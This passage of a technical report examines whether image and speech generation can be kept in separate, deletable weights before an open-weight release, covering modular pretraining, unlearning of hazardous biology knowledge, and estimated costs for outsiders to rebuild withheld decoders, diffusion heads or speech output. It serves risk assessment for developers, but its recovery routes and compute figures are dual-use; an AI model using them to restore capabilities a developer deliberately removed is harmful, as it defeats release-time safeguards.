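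A second experiment is closer to removing an output ability. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removed the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and measured how much of it leaked into the parameters they kept. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these models are tiny, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

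Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models of up to 5 billion parameters in which virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had a small module beside the main network. They scored each model by the fraction of its training the ordinary model would need to do equally well. With half of the training data unlabelled, models scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules had been deleted, compared with 0.85 when the researchers instead removed the labelled texts from the training data. Their explanation is that once a module has specialised, unlabelled text on its subject also trains the module more than the rest of the model.

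Roland and colleagues suggest deleting such modules before an open-weight release. But their method deliberately lets some of the unwanted material update the main network, as about half of the batches on each subject did in the four-subject experiment. This makes the model more competent on the subject but separates it less cleanly. The published weights would therefore have had some direct training on what the developer deleted. The researchers leave open how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

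The methods above must be used from the start of training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents one for finished models. The method, REX, is for mixture-of-experts networks, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. REX adds new experts, trains the router to send hazardous text to them, and trains the original experts on general text while their knowledge of the hazardous subject fades. The developer then deletes the new experts.

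On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the deletion lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, by 48.4 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than 3 percentage points. Later training on 250 million tokens of ordinary material raised the REX model's hazardous score from 32.4% to 42.8%. The score for the best competing unlearning method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

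Jin and colleagues state that some of the knowledge remains, partly in the original experts and partly in weights that REX never changes, including the attention matrices and vocabulary tables. They therefore run a light round of RMU after the deletion to suppress what is left. The result is much better than suppression alone, but the published weights still contain some knowledge that is only suppressed.

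### What routing would mean for pictures

These tests all removed a language model's knowledge of a subject or a language. None removed image or speech generation from a multimodal model, so applying their results to Chameleon is an inference.

Image generation would be easier to label for routing than virology. Much of the difficulty in these experiments is deciding which texts count as hazardous, but in a shared-token model every token to be predicted is identifiable as a word or an image code. The training software could let errors in predicting image codes update only a designated set of parameters, and switch those parameters off whenever the model predicts words. After training, the developer would delete those parameters and keep a model that had learned to read pictures without them.

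The hard part would be deciding how many parameters to designate for image generation. The researchers removed narrow subjects that made up a small share of the training data, and gave them few parameters. Drawing is broader and uses much of what a model knows about the world. With a small set of designated parameters, the model might draw badly, and the developer might then let image errors reach the rest of the network, as Roland and colleagues did with their four subjects.

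Completely blocking image generation from shaping the shared weights could also make a model worse at reading images. The developers of Apertus 1.5 found that letting a model predict image tokens early in training improved its later scores on questions about documents. If that gain comes from errors in predicting image tokens shaping the shared weights, a complete block would prevent it.

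## What it takes to replace a withheld part

A developer who keeps image generation or speech in separate weights can leave those weights out of the download, but outsiders may be able to train replacements or find them elsewhere. How much work this takes depends largely on what the published files contain. Outsiders can use a published encoder to produce training examples for a new decoder, or use a backbone's internal states to guide a new diffusion head. Any speech program can read out the text a model writes.

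### Training a new image decoder

Suppose a developer publishes the encoder that a model needs to read pictures but withholds the decoder. An outsider can run any picture x through the encoder E to get its code, z = E(x), and train a new decoder to recover x from z. Any photograph on the web can serve as a training example, without a caption.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, trained decoders in this way for three public vision encoders that people normally use to recognise images: DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE. They froze each encoder and trained a decoder D to minimise

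L = L1(x̂, x) + ω_L · LPIPS(x̂, x) + ω_G · λ · GAN(x̂, x), where x̂ = D(z)

L1 is the average difference between the pixels of the rebuilt picture x̂ and those of the original. LPIPS compares an image-recognition network's representations of the two pictures, which picks up differences that people would notice. The GAN term discourages blur by using a second network that learns to tell rebuilt pictures from real ones. The decoder's loss falls when that network mistakes a rebuilt picture for a real one. The weights ω_L and ω_G were 1 and 0.75, and λ rescales the GAN term during training to keep it in proportion to the other terms.

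The decoders were trained on 16 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, or about 40,000 steps of 512 pictures each. Their rFID, which is FID computed on rebuilt pictures (lower is better), was 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder were trained together, scored 0.62. A much smaller decoder for DINOv2 scored 0.58 and needed only a fourteenth as much computing per picture as Stable Diffusion's decoder.

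Zheng and colleagues' description of the decoder training gives no GPU-hours, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. The largest decoder needs about 107 billion operations per picture. If training takes ten times that per picture, to cover the backward pass, the encoder and the networks that score the result, the whole run takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 60 hours. Even if this estimate is wrong by several times, a single person could still do the job.

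ImageNet is an easy test because most of its pictures show one object at low resolution. Tong, Zheng and colleagues trained a decoder for a larger SigLIP 2 encoder on up to 73 million images, including web photographs, synthetic pictures and pictures of text (*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, 2026).

| Decoder | ImageNet | Varied web photographs | Pictures of text |
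|---|---|---|---|
| New decoder, trained on ImageNet only | 0.462 | 0.970 | 2.640 |
| New decoder, trained on 73 million images | 0.435 | 0.702 | 1.621 |
| Autoencoder of the image generator SDXL | 0.930 | 1.168 | 2.057 |
| Autoencoder of the image generator FLUX | 0.288 | 0.410 | 0.638 |

All figures are rFID. The replacement decoder beats one professional autoencoder throughout and loses to the other, most clearly on text. The kind of training images mattered as much as the number. Adding tens of millions of web and synthetic images barely improved the rendering of text, but then adding 9 million images of text cut the error by a third. An outsider who cares mostly about faces would presumably train on images of faces.

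These encoders produce continuous features, whereas the withheld decoder of a shared-token model takes whole-number codes as input. The procedure is the same for codes, and NVIDIA has used it on its own tokenizer. According to *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), the company trained the encoder and decoder together for 480,000 steps, then froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 190,000. An outsider would start that last stage from a worse position, because NVIDIA's decoder already worked when the encoder was frozen.

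A replacement decoder also has to handle codes that the backbone generates, which may differ slightly from those of real photographs. Zheng and colleagues prepared their decoders for this by adding random noise to the features during training. Tong and colleagues found that adding noise helped early in the image generator's training but made almost no difference later.

### Codes that keep only the meaning

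No decoder can recover detail that the encoder threw away, so a developer could choose image tokens that record what a picture shows but little about how it looks. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Know, then Draw*, tested tokens of this kind, made by rounding the features of a vision encoder that Alibaba had trained to read images. A decoder trained on them scored an rFID of 40.5, against 1.04 for a tokenizer designed for reconstruction. The decoder's pictures resembled the originals only loosely.

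The detail missing from the tokens would hinder a plain decoder, but outsiders can train a diffusion model to fill it in. Mao and colleagues first trained a backbone of 250 million parameters to predict the tokens from captions. They then froze it and added 150 million parameters that turn noise into pixels, guided by the tokens. In one version, the tokenizer had never had a decoder, so the backbone alone could not produce an image. With the added parameters, this version scored 0.65 on GenEval. The version with reconstruction-oriented tokens, which could already produce images without the added parameters, scored 0.55 with them.

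An outsider who has a backbone that writes tokens and a published encoder, but no decoder, is in almost the same position. The experiment is small, and its score of 0.65 is well below the best current scores, but it suggests that an outsider can still build a replacement renderer when the tokens carry only meaning, though the renderer has to be larger.

### When the matching encoder is missing too

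If the developer can withhold the encoder along with the decoder, an outsider can no longer get matched pairs of pictures and codes. The developer can do this when the model uses separate encoders for reading and drawing, but not with a shared-token model like Chameleon, which reads pictures through the same codes that it writes. Without the drawing encoder, an outsider could still make the backbone generate codes from captions, but would never see the picture that belongs to a given code.

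Speech models often fall into this category. In Qwen3-Omni, the audio encoder produces features for the Thinker, while the Talker outputs codes of a different kind. If Alibaba had published the Talker but withheld Code2Wav and whatever turns recordings into the Talker's codes, an outsider would have had no pairs of code and sound to learn from. The simplest workaround would be to discard the Talker and its codes and train a new speech network on public codes.

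Withholding a decoder can also be ineffective when a model uses public codes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs Diffusion Image* describes a generator that NVIDIA made by adding the image codes of Emu3.5, an earlier open model, to a text model's vocabulary. The generator has about 8 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA's model card, *NL Diffusion Image* (2026), and scores 0.90 on GenEval. If NVIDIA had withheld the decoder, users could have gotten it from Emu3.5.

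### Training a new diffusion head

When a developer publishes only the backbone, an outsider can train a diffusion model on its internal states. MetaQueries did this while keeping the backbone frozen. Its largest version, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, scored 0.80 on GenEval after another model rewrote the prompts. Alibaba had built Qwen2.5-VL to read images and write text, so the experiment added image output that the published model had never had.

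The images also reflected some of the backbone's knowledge. Pan and colleagues tested this with WISE, a set of prompts that a model can illustrate correctly only if it knows some fact about culture, science or geography. The versions with backbones of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters both scored 0.55, while the version with a backbone of half a billion scored 0.46. FLUX.1-dev, a much larger dedicated generator, scored 0.50. GPT-4o scored 0.89, but on only a fifth of the prompts.

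The learned queries matter for this ability. Replacing them with the backbone's states for the prompt's words made little difference on ordinary prompts but lowered the WISE score from 0.55 to 0.48. Those states describe the question, while the queries come after it and can collect what the backbone computes in response. An outsider can train the queries without anything the developer can withhold, so the need for them is not a barrier.

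Adding more abilities took little extra training. Pan and colleagues trained their smallest version for 1,000 more steps on public data so that it could edit photographs. Three passes over 2.4 million image pairs trained it to place a given subject in a new scene. On one DreamBench measure of how closely the new picture matches the original subject, it scored 0.737. Real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774, and DreamBooth, a method that needs separate training for every subject, scored 0.668.

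Pan and colleagues started from a finished diffusion model, while Tong and colleagues trained theirs from scratch and found that a published vision encoder helps in that case too. Their model generated SigLIP 2 features, which their new decoder turned into pixels. Measured by GenEval score, it learned about four times as fast as an identical model that worked in the compressed space of FLUX's autoencoder.

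Existing open generators also supply training data. Tong and colleagues produced 24.7 million pictures with the open-weight model FLUX.1-schnell. Their generator scored 0.45 on GenEval after training on synthetic pictures alone, 0.26 after training on web pictures alone, and 0.50 after training on both. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Labs-Image on 374 million examples, including 48 million pictures from Z-Image.

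The best published figure for the compute required comes from Mao and colleagues. They used the frozen Qwen3-4B language model to process captions and trained everything else, about 3 billion parameters, in roughly 6,600 NVIDIA H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $20,000 at three dollars an hour. The model scored 0.86 on GenEval, although they rewrote the prompts and selected among several attempts. They estimate that training took one forty-eighth of the compute used for Z-Image-Base, a 2025 model with a similar score on long prompts, which implies more than 300,000 GPU-hours for Z-Image-Base.

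About 60% of the training compute went to the network that predicts image tokens and 40% to the diffusion part. An outsider who already had a backbone that could write image tokens would need to train only the diffusion part, which would take about 2,600 GPU-hours at this scale.

Retraining a text model to predict image tokens takes more work. NVIDIA started from Nemotron 3 Nano, a text model with 30 billion parameters, and trained it for 195,000 steps on images of increasing size. It also had to train the image tokenizer on 153 million images. It then improved the model by reinforcement learning, with another model scoring groups of 32 attempts at each prompt. NVIDIA reports the steps and the data but not the total compute.

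### Adding speech to a text model

Speech output has taken less compute to add than image output, at least at small scale. *SLAM-Omni* (2024) reports adding it to Qwen2-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model, in about 15 hours on four A100 GPUs. That is about 60 GPU-hours, 15 times what *Anole* used to train Chameleon's output rows. The training data, VoiceAssistant-400K, were already public. However, the training changed all of the language model's parameters, so it could also have changed how the model writes.

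Other projects leave more of the original model unchanged. *Stream-Omni* (2025) describes a system built on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Its developers added three speech layers below these and five above, each the same size as a Llama layer. They took the speech codes and vocoder from CosyVoice, an open text-to-speech system, instead of developing their own. They trained on eight H800 GPUs, but the paper's description of the set-up does not give the training time.

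The training data usually come from text-to-speech software. *Mini-Omni* (2024) used it to turn an existing set of written conversations into 1.5 million spoken questions and answers, and added about 8,000 hours of recordings. *OpenOmni* (2025) needed only 300,000 instructions with spoken replies to train a small speech network that runs after the language model.

Replacing a withheld part takes more skill than these figures suggest. OpenOmni's speech network did not train properly until its developers put a mixture-of-experts layer in front of it. But an outsider who copies the published design avoids that problem.

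None of the four projects tried to restore a part that a developer had withheld. They show that speech output can be added to a text model, but not that the result would match Alibaba's Talker. Qwen2-0.5B is also far smaller than Qwen3-Omni's Thinker, and fully retraining a 30-billion-parameter model would take much more than 60 GPU-hours. A team working with the Thinker would probably freeze it and train a separate speech network on its text output.

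### Published costs and results

The table lists what outsiders can work with after each kind of withholding. The Chameleon and Tuna-2 cases come from earlier sections.

| Withheld part | What an outsider still has | What the outsider trains | Published cost | Quality against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image decoder | The matching encoder and any pictures | A new decoder | Zheng and colleagues: 16 passes over 1.28 million pictures. **GPU-hours: no measurement** | **No measurement.** rFID 0.49, against 0.62 for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder |
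| Image rows of the output head (Chameleon) | The backbone, encoder and decoder | 33.6 million numbers | About 4 A100 GPU-hours | **No measurement** for this version |
| A few layers of the backbone and flow head (Tuna-2) | All the other layers | The missing layers | **No measurement** | **No measurement** |
| Diffusion head | The backbone and a public diffusion model | Queries, a connector and the diffusion model | Pan and colleagues: 8 passes over 25 million captioned pictures. **GPU-hours: no measurement** | **No measurement.** GenEval 0.80 |
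| The whole image-generating side | A language model that processes captions | A generator of about 3 billion parameters | Mao and colleagues: 6,600 H100 GPU-hours | **No measurement.** GenEval 0.86 |
| Speech-code network and vocoder | The language model and public speech parts | New speech output | *SLAM-Omni*: 60 A100 GPU-hours for a model of 0.5 billion parameters | **No measurement** |
| Vocoder and its matching encoder | Speech codes without the matching sound | Probably a new speech-code network | **No measurement** | **No measurement** |

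The last column is nearly empty because a fair comparison needs the withheld part, which only the developer has. The Anole group came closest in later work, when it fully retrained the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and the result performed about as well as the version Meta kept. A developer could fill in the column before a release by deleting the part, giving a separate team the remaining files and a fixed budget, and comparing the team's replacement with the original.

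### Downloading a separate generator

Most people who want pictures would download an image generator and use it with or without the language model, rather than train anything.

FLUX 3 Image Klein, which the German company Black Forest Labs released on 15 October 2026, is the strongest open image generator that people can run at home, according to the company's own tests. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) places it ahead of the larger open models Qwen-Image 2.1 and Krea 2 in generating images from text, and ahead of two closed models. It gained 91 Elo points over the company's previous small model, which means judges would prefer its picture to the older model's about 63% of the time. Because the company ran these comparisons itself, they are weaker evidence than an independent ranking.

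The model has 5.6 billion parameters and runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. On the fastest consumer card, it makes a one-megapixel picture in about four seconds. It also edits photographs and accepts up to ten reference images, so it has the ability that OpenAI singled out as a new risk when moving image generation into GPT-4o. Black Forest Labs published a base version for further training, which popular tools supported from the first day.

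NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Image followed on 25 November. The Chinese news report *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (凤凰网, 2026) lists several tests on which NVIDIA's full system beat OpenAI's GPT Image 2, including BizGenEval (86.0 to 83.2). GPT Image 2 scored higher on two others. The full system also uses models that plan and select pictures, so the scores do not measure the generator alone. The licence covers only non-commercial research and evaluation, and NVIDIA's reference set-up needs four H100 GPUs, so FLUX 3 Image Klein is the more practical substitute for most people.

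A text-to-speech system such as CosyVoice can replace withheld speech output without further training, but the listener may wait longer for the answer because two programs have to run one after the other.

### What a withheld part still prevents

A generator with access to a language model's internal states can draw on the model's knowledge, an advantage that Pan and colleagues measured with WISE. A separate generator lacks this access, but the language model can put its knowledge into a text prompt. In the Yellowstone example, it can write a prompt for the flag of the United States and pass that to any generator.

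NVIDIA's results suggest that guiding a separate image generator with a language model's written plan works very well. The generator alone scored 46.3 out of 100 on WISE Verified, a later version of the WISE test. It scored 88.6 when a language model planned the picture and another model chose the best of up to four attempts. Integral, which draws on its backbone's states directly, scored 78.8. The figures don't isolate what the written plan adds, because planning and selection both contributed to NVIDIA's gain and the system could search the web when a request called for outside facts. They do show that a generator can use a language model's knowledge without any connection to its internal states, so a developer who publishes a capable text model has published most of what such a planner needs.

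Text is a poor substitute for a model's internal features when the information they carry is hard to describe. In speech translation, a text-to-speech program that receives only the translated sentence can't reproduce the speaker's rhythm and timbre, which Qwen3-Omni's Talker takes from the Thinker's features. An outsider could train a new Talker on those features, since the Thinker would still produce them, but the published costs above are for systems that mainly speak an answer.

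A particular voice is harder to recover. A product's built-in voices come from recordings that the developer used to train the speech network, and the text backbone contains no trace of them if the developer trained the two separately. Leaving out the speech network then keeps those exact voices out of the download. Someone with a good recording of one could still imitate it using another program. A scammer could likewise use a recording of someone's relative to fake a distress call, without the withheld network.

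## What separate output parts cost in quality

Making image or speech output separate enough to delete before a release may weaken the model. Learning to generate pictures may no longer help the model interpret them, or vice versa. Information may be lost as it passes from one part to another. The model may need two sets of weights for tasks that one set could do. But separation also has a benefit, because two training objectives can't pull the same weights in different directions if each has its own.

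Whether a model's parts can be separated is a different question from how they were trained. BAGEL's image-generating weights were trained alongside the rest of the model, but a developer can still delete them. MetaQueries kept the backbone frozen while training the image parts to work with it. Many comparisons vary both separability and training method, so a modular system may score badly only because its parts were trained separately.

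People who download the release are affected if the model becomes worse at writing or interpreting pictures, but worse image generation affects only the version that the developer keeps.

### Interference in fully shared weights

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared three layouts of the same small model. The researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B language model and added layers that take in patches of raw pixels. The model also produced images as pixels, so none of its visual skill came from a pretrained image encoder or decoder. Every version trained for 210,000 steps.

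In the fully shared layout, the language model's weights process text, pictures to be interpreted and pictures being generated. The layout split by data type uses those weights only for text and processes all pictures with a second set of weights trained from scratch. The layout split by task uses the second set only for pictures being generated.

| Layout | Training | Documents and charts | Detail and spatial perception | GenEval2 | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
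|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | One task only | 71.96 | 60.72 | 51.16 | 79.11 | 7.05 |
| Fully shared | Both tasks | 72.12 | 61.77 | 51.03 | 78.12 | 5.92 |
| Split by data type | One task only | 66.84 | 59.54 | 57.55 | 82.06 | 7.72 |
| Split by data type | Both tasks | 62.11 | 57.49 | 63.47 | 83.09 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Both tasks | 72.09 | 62.38 | 63.96 | 82.31 | 7.90 |

Higher scores are better throughout. In the "one task only" rows, the two interpretation scores come from a model trained only to interpret pictures, and the other three come from a model trained only to generate them. GenEval2 checks whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, and HPSv3 predicts how much people would like the picture.

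In the fully shared model, learning to generate pictures slightly improved its interpretation of images. The researchers tested the model's frozen layers and found that after generation training the layers contained more information about object classes, outlines and depth. But image generation got worse, with the HPSv3 score falling by about a sixth, although the model followed prompts almost as well as before.

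Splitting by data type reversed the pattern. Generation improved, but the score on documents and charts fell by almost five points from an already lower base. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model interprets pictures better when it processes them with the same weights as text.

Splitting by task avoided both losses. Images the model interprets follow the same path as in the fully shared layout, so the interpretation-only model in the first row is a fair baseline here too. When trained on both tasks, the split model matched or beat that baseline and scored almost 13 points higher on GenEval2 than the fully shared model trained on both.

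The split-by-task layout was the best overall in this experiment, and it is separable because a developer can delete image generation and keep interpretation. Part of its lead may have causes other than the split, since it had more weights than the fully shared model and the researchers gave it an extra training task, rebuilding pictures from copies with half of the patches hidden.

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from the design of BAGEL at the Chinese company ByteDance. The team compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model: one that shared all its weights, one with a second feed-forward network for generated pictures, and one with a second copy of every weight. All three used the same data and the same compute per token. The version with a full second copy generally had the lowest training loss,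 most clearly for image generation. The paper gives only loss curves for this test, so the size of the advantage in benchmark points is unknown.

In August 2026, researchers at Meta and Oxford looked for where in the network the interference arises. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* describes models trained from scratch on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens. The fully shared model did worse than single-purpose models on both text and images. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 0.272 higher, and its image loss was 0.0537 higher. With separate feed-forward networks for text and images, perplexity was 0.211 lower than in the single-purpose models and image loss was 0.0168 lower.

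Those gains depend on unrealistically easy data. The researchers paired ordinary text with pictures of one solid colour, and ordinary photographs with text made of repeated letters. When they paired ordinary text with ordinary photographs, perplexity was 0.075 worse than in a text-only model, even with separate feed-forward networks. They concluded that simple material in one medium helps the other, while complex material competes with it for capacity.

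Deng and colleagues got their best results with BAGEL by duplicating the attention matrices as well, while still letting words and image patches attend to each other. In Meta's test, separating attention stopped words and image patches from attending to each other at all, and the gain in perplexity shrank from 0.211 to 0.045. Together the results suggest that this exchange of information matters more than whether both kinds of token use the same matrices. A developer can keep the exchange during training and still delete one side afterwards.

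### Whether generating pictures teaches a model to interpret them

Meta's August study found that, in general use, training a model to generate images did not make it better at interpreting them. If it did, a developer who left out generation training would lose that benefit. The researchers held interpretation data at 50 billion tokens and added between 0 and 200 billion tokens of generation data. Scores on interpretation tests varied slightly without a trend, as did language scores in a parallel experiment. More interpretation data, however, brought a large and clear improvement in generation. The pattern held when the team replaced its image encoder with raw pixels, two separate encoders, or image tokens.

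Wu and colleagues did find gains, on tasks they chose because both abilities draw on the same knowledge. They trained one split-by-task model to solve geometry problems and another to draw and edit geometric diagrams as well. The second scored 65.39 on Geometry3K, against 59.90 for the first, and 74.30 against 71.80 on MathVista, a broader mathematics test. As a control, they used the same diagrams to train a model to describe pictures in words. This helped less on three of the four tests and slightly more on the fourth.

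The same effect appeared in two other areas. Training a model to convert icons into drawing code and code into icons improved both directions, especially code to icon, where the score rose from 80.21 to 86.52. On questions about three-dimensional space, adding related generation tasks raised the average over nine tests from 57.15 to 59.01.

The choice of task probably explains the disagreement better than scale does, because the two teams used models of similar size. Meta trained on general captioned photographs and tested general skills. Its researchers also ran a controlled experiment that helps to reconcile the results. They rendered about a million simple scenes of coloured shapes, then removed one colour or shape from the interpretation data but left it in the generation data. The model could draw the missing item but could not answer questions about it. When the researchers put the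 item back into the training mixture for 2,000 steps, this model learned to recognise it faster than a model with no earlier training on it, and its average accuracy over those steps was 0.13 to 0.27 higher. Training on generation had given the model knowledge that it could not use to answer questions until it was trained to do so.

Other work shows that generation training can harm interpretation. *Tuna* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of feeding pictures to a model with a shared backbone of 1.5 billion parameters. With one encoder for interpretation and another for generation, adding generation lowered the score on GQA, a test of questions about photographs, from 58.1 to 56.5. With a single representation for both purposes, the score rose from 57.4 to 58.2. The single representation also scored higher on GenEval, at 79.4 against 78.3. Separate encoders gave worse results in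 this comparison, but the backbone still processed both kinds of visual feature with one set of weights. BAGEL separates the weights as well, so the result doesn't transfer to it directly.

Where joint training helps, deleting the image generator afterwards should preserve the gain, which training the generator separately would lose. In the split-by-task layout, the generation weights play no part in computing a text answer. A developer could therefore train the whole model on geometry and diagrams, delete the generation weights, and publish a model that still scores 65.39 on Geometry3K. Wu and colleagues did not try this, but it follows from the layout.

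### Adding images to a finished model

Systems such as Mural and Integral add image generation to a finished language model. The August study offers evidence on whether that is too late. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, but the number of text-only tokens before images were introduced varied. The longer the text-only phase, the worse the model became at interpreting and generating images. But models that started on images later also saw fewer image tokens, with totals ranging from about 500 billion down to about 100 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting late from the effect of seeing fewer images.

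Two further tests did find differences between them. In one, the models went through text-only phases of different lengths, then all trained on the same 200 billion tokens of mixed data. Models with long text-only phases gave less attention to image tokens, and their image-specific networks were less active. The researchers call this vision laziness, and suggest that a strong language model learns to guess from the text instead of using the image.

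The other test used mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. In one version, image data was added only after 60% of training, at a higher density so that the total amount of image data stayed the same.

| Version | Language accuracy (%) | Interpreting pictures (%) | GenEval | Image loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the start | 52.86 | 41.42 | 0.467 | 0.261 |
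| Images after 60% of training | 51.78 | 40.66 | 0.471 | 0.269 |
| Images from the start, fully shared network | 52.03 | 40.49 | 0.459 | 0.266 |
| Images from the start, less generation data | 54.31 | 43.08 | 0.482 | 0.272 |

The late version scored about one point lower on language and less than one point lower on interpretation, but slightly higher on GenEval. When the amount of image data is equal, the late version's loss of quality therefore looks small at this scale.

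The late version also postponed interpretation and generation together. A developer who attaches a generator to a model such as Qwen3.5-9B, as Integral's designers did, postpones only generation, because the model has already learned to interpret pictures. Meta found that generation data hardly affects interpretation, which suggests that the published model loses little from being trained in this order.

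The last row of the table is encouraging for the same reason. That version spent 5% of its training on generation instead of 25%, and the rest on text and interpretation, and it improved on everything except image loss. Much of what generation requires comes from the other two abilities.

However, training the abilities in separate stages worked badly when nothing protected the earlier ones. The researchers tried all six orders of language, interpretation and generation, and every order scored lower on the visual tests than joint training. Replaying some of the earlier data helped only a little. Freezing the finished model prevents it from forgetting earlier abilities, but also prevents it from learning anything from the new task.

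### What goes missing between the parts

Deng and colleagues decided against connecting a language model to a separate diffusion model because the language model would have to compress everything it knows about the conversation into a fairly small number of vectors. They acknowledge that such systems train quickly, need little data and can do well on standard benchmarks. The vectors may be enough for "a red cube" but not for a request that depends on several earlier pictures and a page of text. Their model, BAGEL, instead lets the language and image-generation parts exchange information in every layer, which needs much more computing to train. Their argument is plausible, but the paper's own controlled test compared different kinds of integrated model, with no external diffusion model.

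Wu and colleagues measured a loss of this kind with edits that require reasoning, where the instruction doesn't spell out the change. They trained three copies of one split-by-task model on the same examples. One copy worked out the edit, wrote an explicit instruction and produced the picture. The other two formed a pipeline, with a planner that wrote the instruction and an executor that carried it out. The executor also received the original picture and the user's request, so it lacked only the planner's reasoning and internal states.

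The single model succeeded on 68 of 360 RISEBench edits (18.88%) and the pipeline on 60 (16.66%). Chance could explain some of that gap, and the pipeline did better on edits that required logic. On KRIS-Bench, another test of reasoning in image editing, the single model scored 68.33 and the pipeline 66.48. Both systems had the same removable generation weights, so any loss in the pipeline came from training its stages separately and having them communicate in text.

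Most image generators also join two separately trained parts. One produces a compressed version of the picture, and the other, the decoder of an autoencoder, turns it into pixels. The autoencoder usually stays frozen while the rest of the model trains, so further training can't recover detail that it discards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a model without an autoencoder in *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models*.

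Removing the autoencoder made the images worse. With the same data and architecture, the model that generated pixels directly scored 0.25 on GenEval, while the model with a frozen autoencoder scored 0.52. The pixel model's images had distorted objects and incoherent layouts because it had to learn composition and fine texture from the same raw signal.

The researchers then trained the model to plan each image roughly before generating it. They took features from the encoder the model uses to interpret pictures and sorted them into 16,384 numbered codes. The model predicts a grid of these codes, which captures objects and layout, and then attends to the grid while removing noise from the pixels. With this method, Representation Forcing, the pixel model scored 0.76 on GenEval and the autoencoder model 0.77. The plan accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the separately trained autoencoder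 now made little difference. But GenEval mostly tests the number and position of objects, so a loss of fine detail would hardly affect the score.

The models did differ in image interpretation. When both used Representation Forcing, the pixel model beat the autoencoder model on six of eight tests, including the university-level test MMMU, where it scored 54.2 against 49.6. A sister model with no image generation did at least as well as the pixel model on seven of the eight tests. It scored 56.2 on MMMU and 86.0 on questions about charts, where the pixel model scored 81.3. All these scores come from before any final instruction training, which might narrow the gap. They suggest that a developer who trains a model to both interpret and generate images, then releases only the interpretation part, may release a model slightly worse at interpretation than a specialist would have been.

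Meta's Tuna models are a second example of the same join. Tuna has an autoencoder followed by a pretrained image encoder, Tuna-R removes the autoencoder, and Tuna-2 removes both. In the Tuna-2 paper, Liu and colleagues report these results for versions built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Test | What it measures | Tuna | Tuna-R | Tuna-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench | Reading text in pictures | 74.3 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
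| V* | Finding small details | 52.4 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
| MMMU | University-level questions | 49.8 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| GenEval | Content of generated pictures | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| ImgEdit | Editing on instruction | 4.31 | 4.18 | 4.09 |
| Choice of GPT-5.4 | Share of prompts on which the model's pictures looked best | 22.3% | 35.7% | 32.1% |

Dropping the autoencoder helped most with small print and small objects, which compression tends to blur. It slightly lowered the scores for prompt-following and editing, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both judged the pixel models' pictures better in realism and texture. Which design looks better at generating images depends on the benchmark.

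Scale matters too. Tuna-R led Tuna-2 on interpretation early in training, and Tuna-2 overtook it only with more data. In a smaller trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Tuna-2 scored 48.2 on GenEval and Tuna scored 57.2. A developer with a modest budget would therefore probably do better with pretrained parts.

### Comparisons between finished models

Published scores aren't reliable enough to show, by ranking models, how separate output parts affect quality. In *TorchUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran many multimodal models under a single test procedure. BAGEL scored 78.8% on GenEval, while its published score is 82%, or 88% when another model rewrites the prompts first. Emu3, a model that generates image tokens, scored 45.8%, against a published 66%. Emu3's gap is much larger than the three-point difference between Tuna and Tuna-2 on GenEval, or the one-point difference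 between a shared encoder and two separate ones.

Even when tested by the same procedure, the models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of separate output parts. Emu3.5, a token-based model with 34 billion parameters, edited images best but scored 0.292 on MMMU, against 0.519 for BAGEL. Luo and colleagues suggest that a design optimised for generation may compromise fine-grained interpretation. That fits the evidence of interference in fully shared weights, but the two models also had different training data. Size explains little, since Ovis-U1, a model with only 3.6 billion parameters that generates images by diffusion, had the highest GenEval score, 90.05%.

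### Costs that remain when the parts train together

Joint training can avoid much of the loss described so far, but it still requires storing extra weights. Half of BAGEL's parameters serve only generation. According to *Understanding and Harnessing Sparsity in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025), Qwen-Image attaches a generator of 20.42 billion parameters to an interpreter of 7.62 billion, while Ming-Omni attaches a generator of 2.51 billion to an interpreter of 17.12 billion. The proportion of extra weights therefore depends far more on the designer's choices than on separability.

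The main drawback of separate output parts is the extra memory they need, since each token still uses only one set of weights. A release without image generation doesn't need even that extra memory, because its files leave out the second set.

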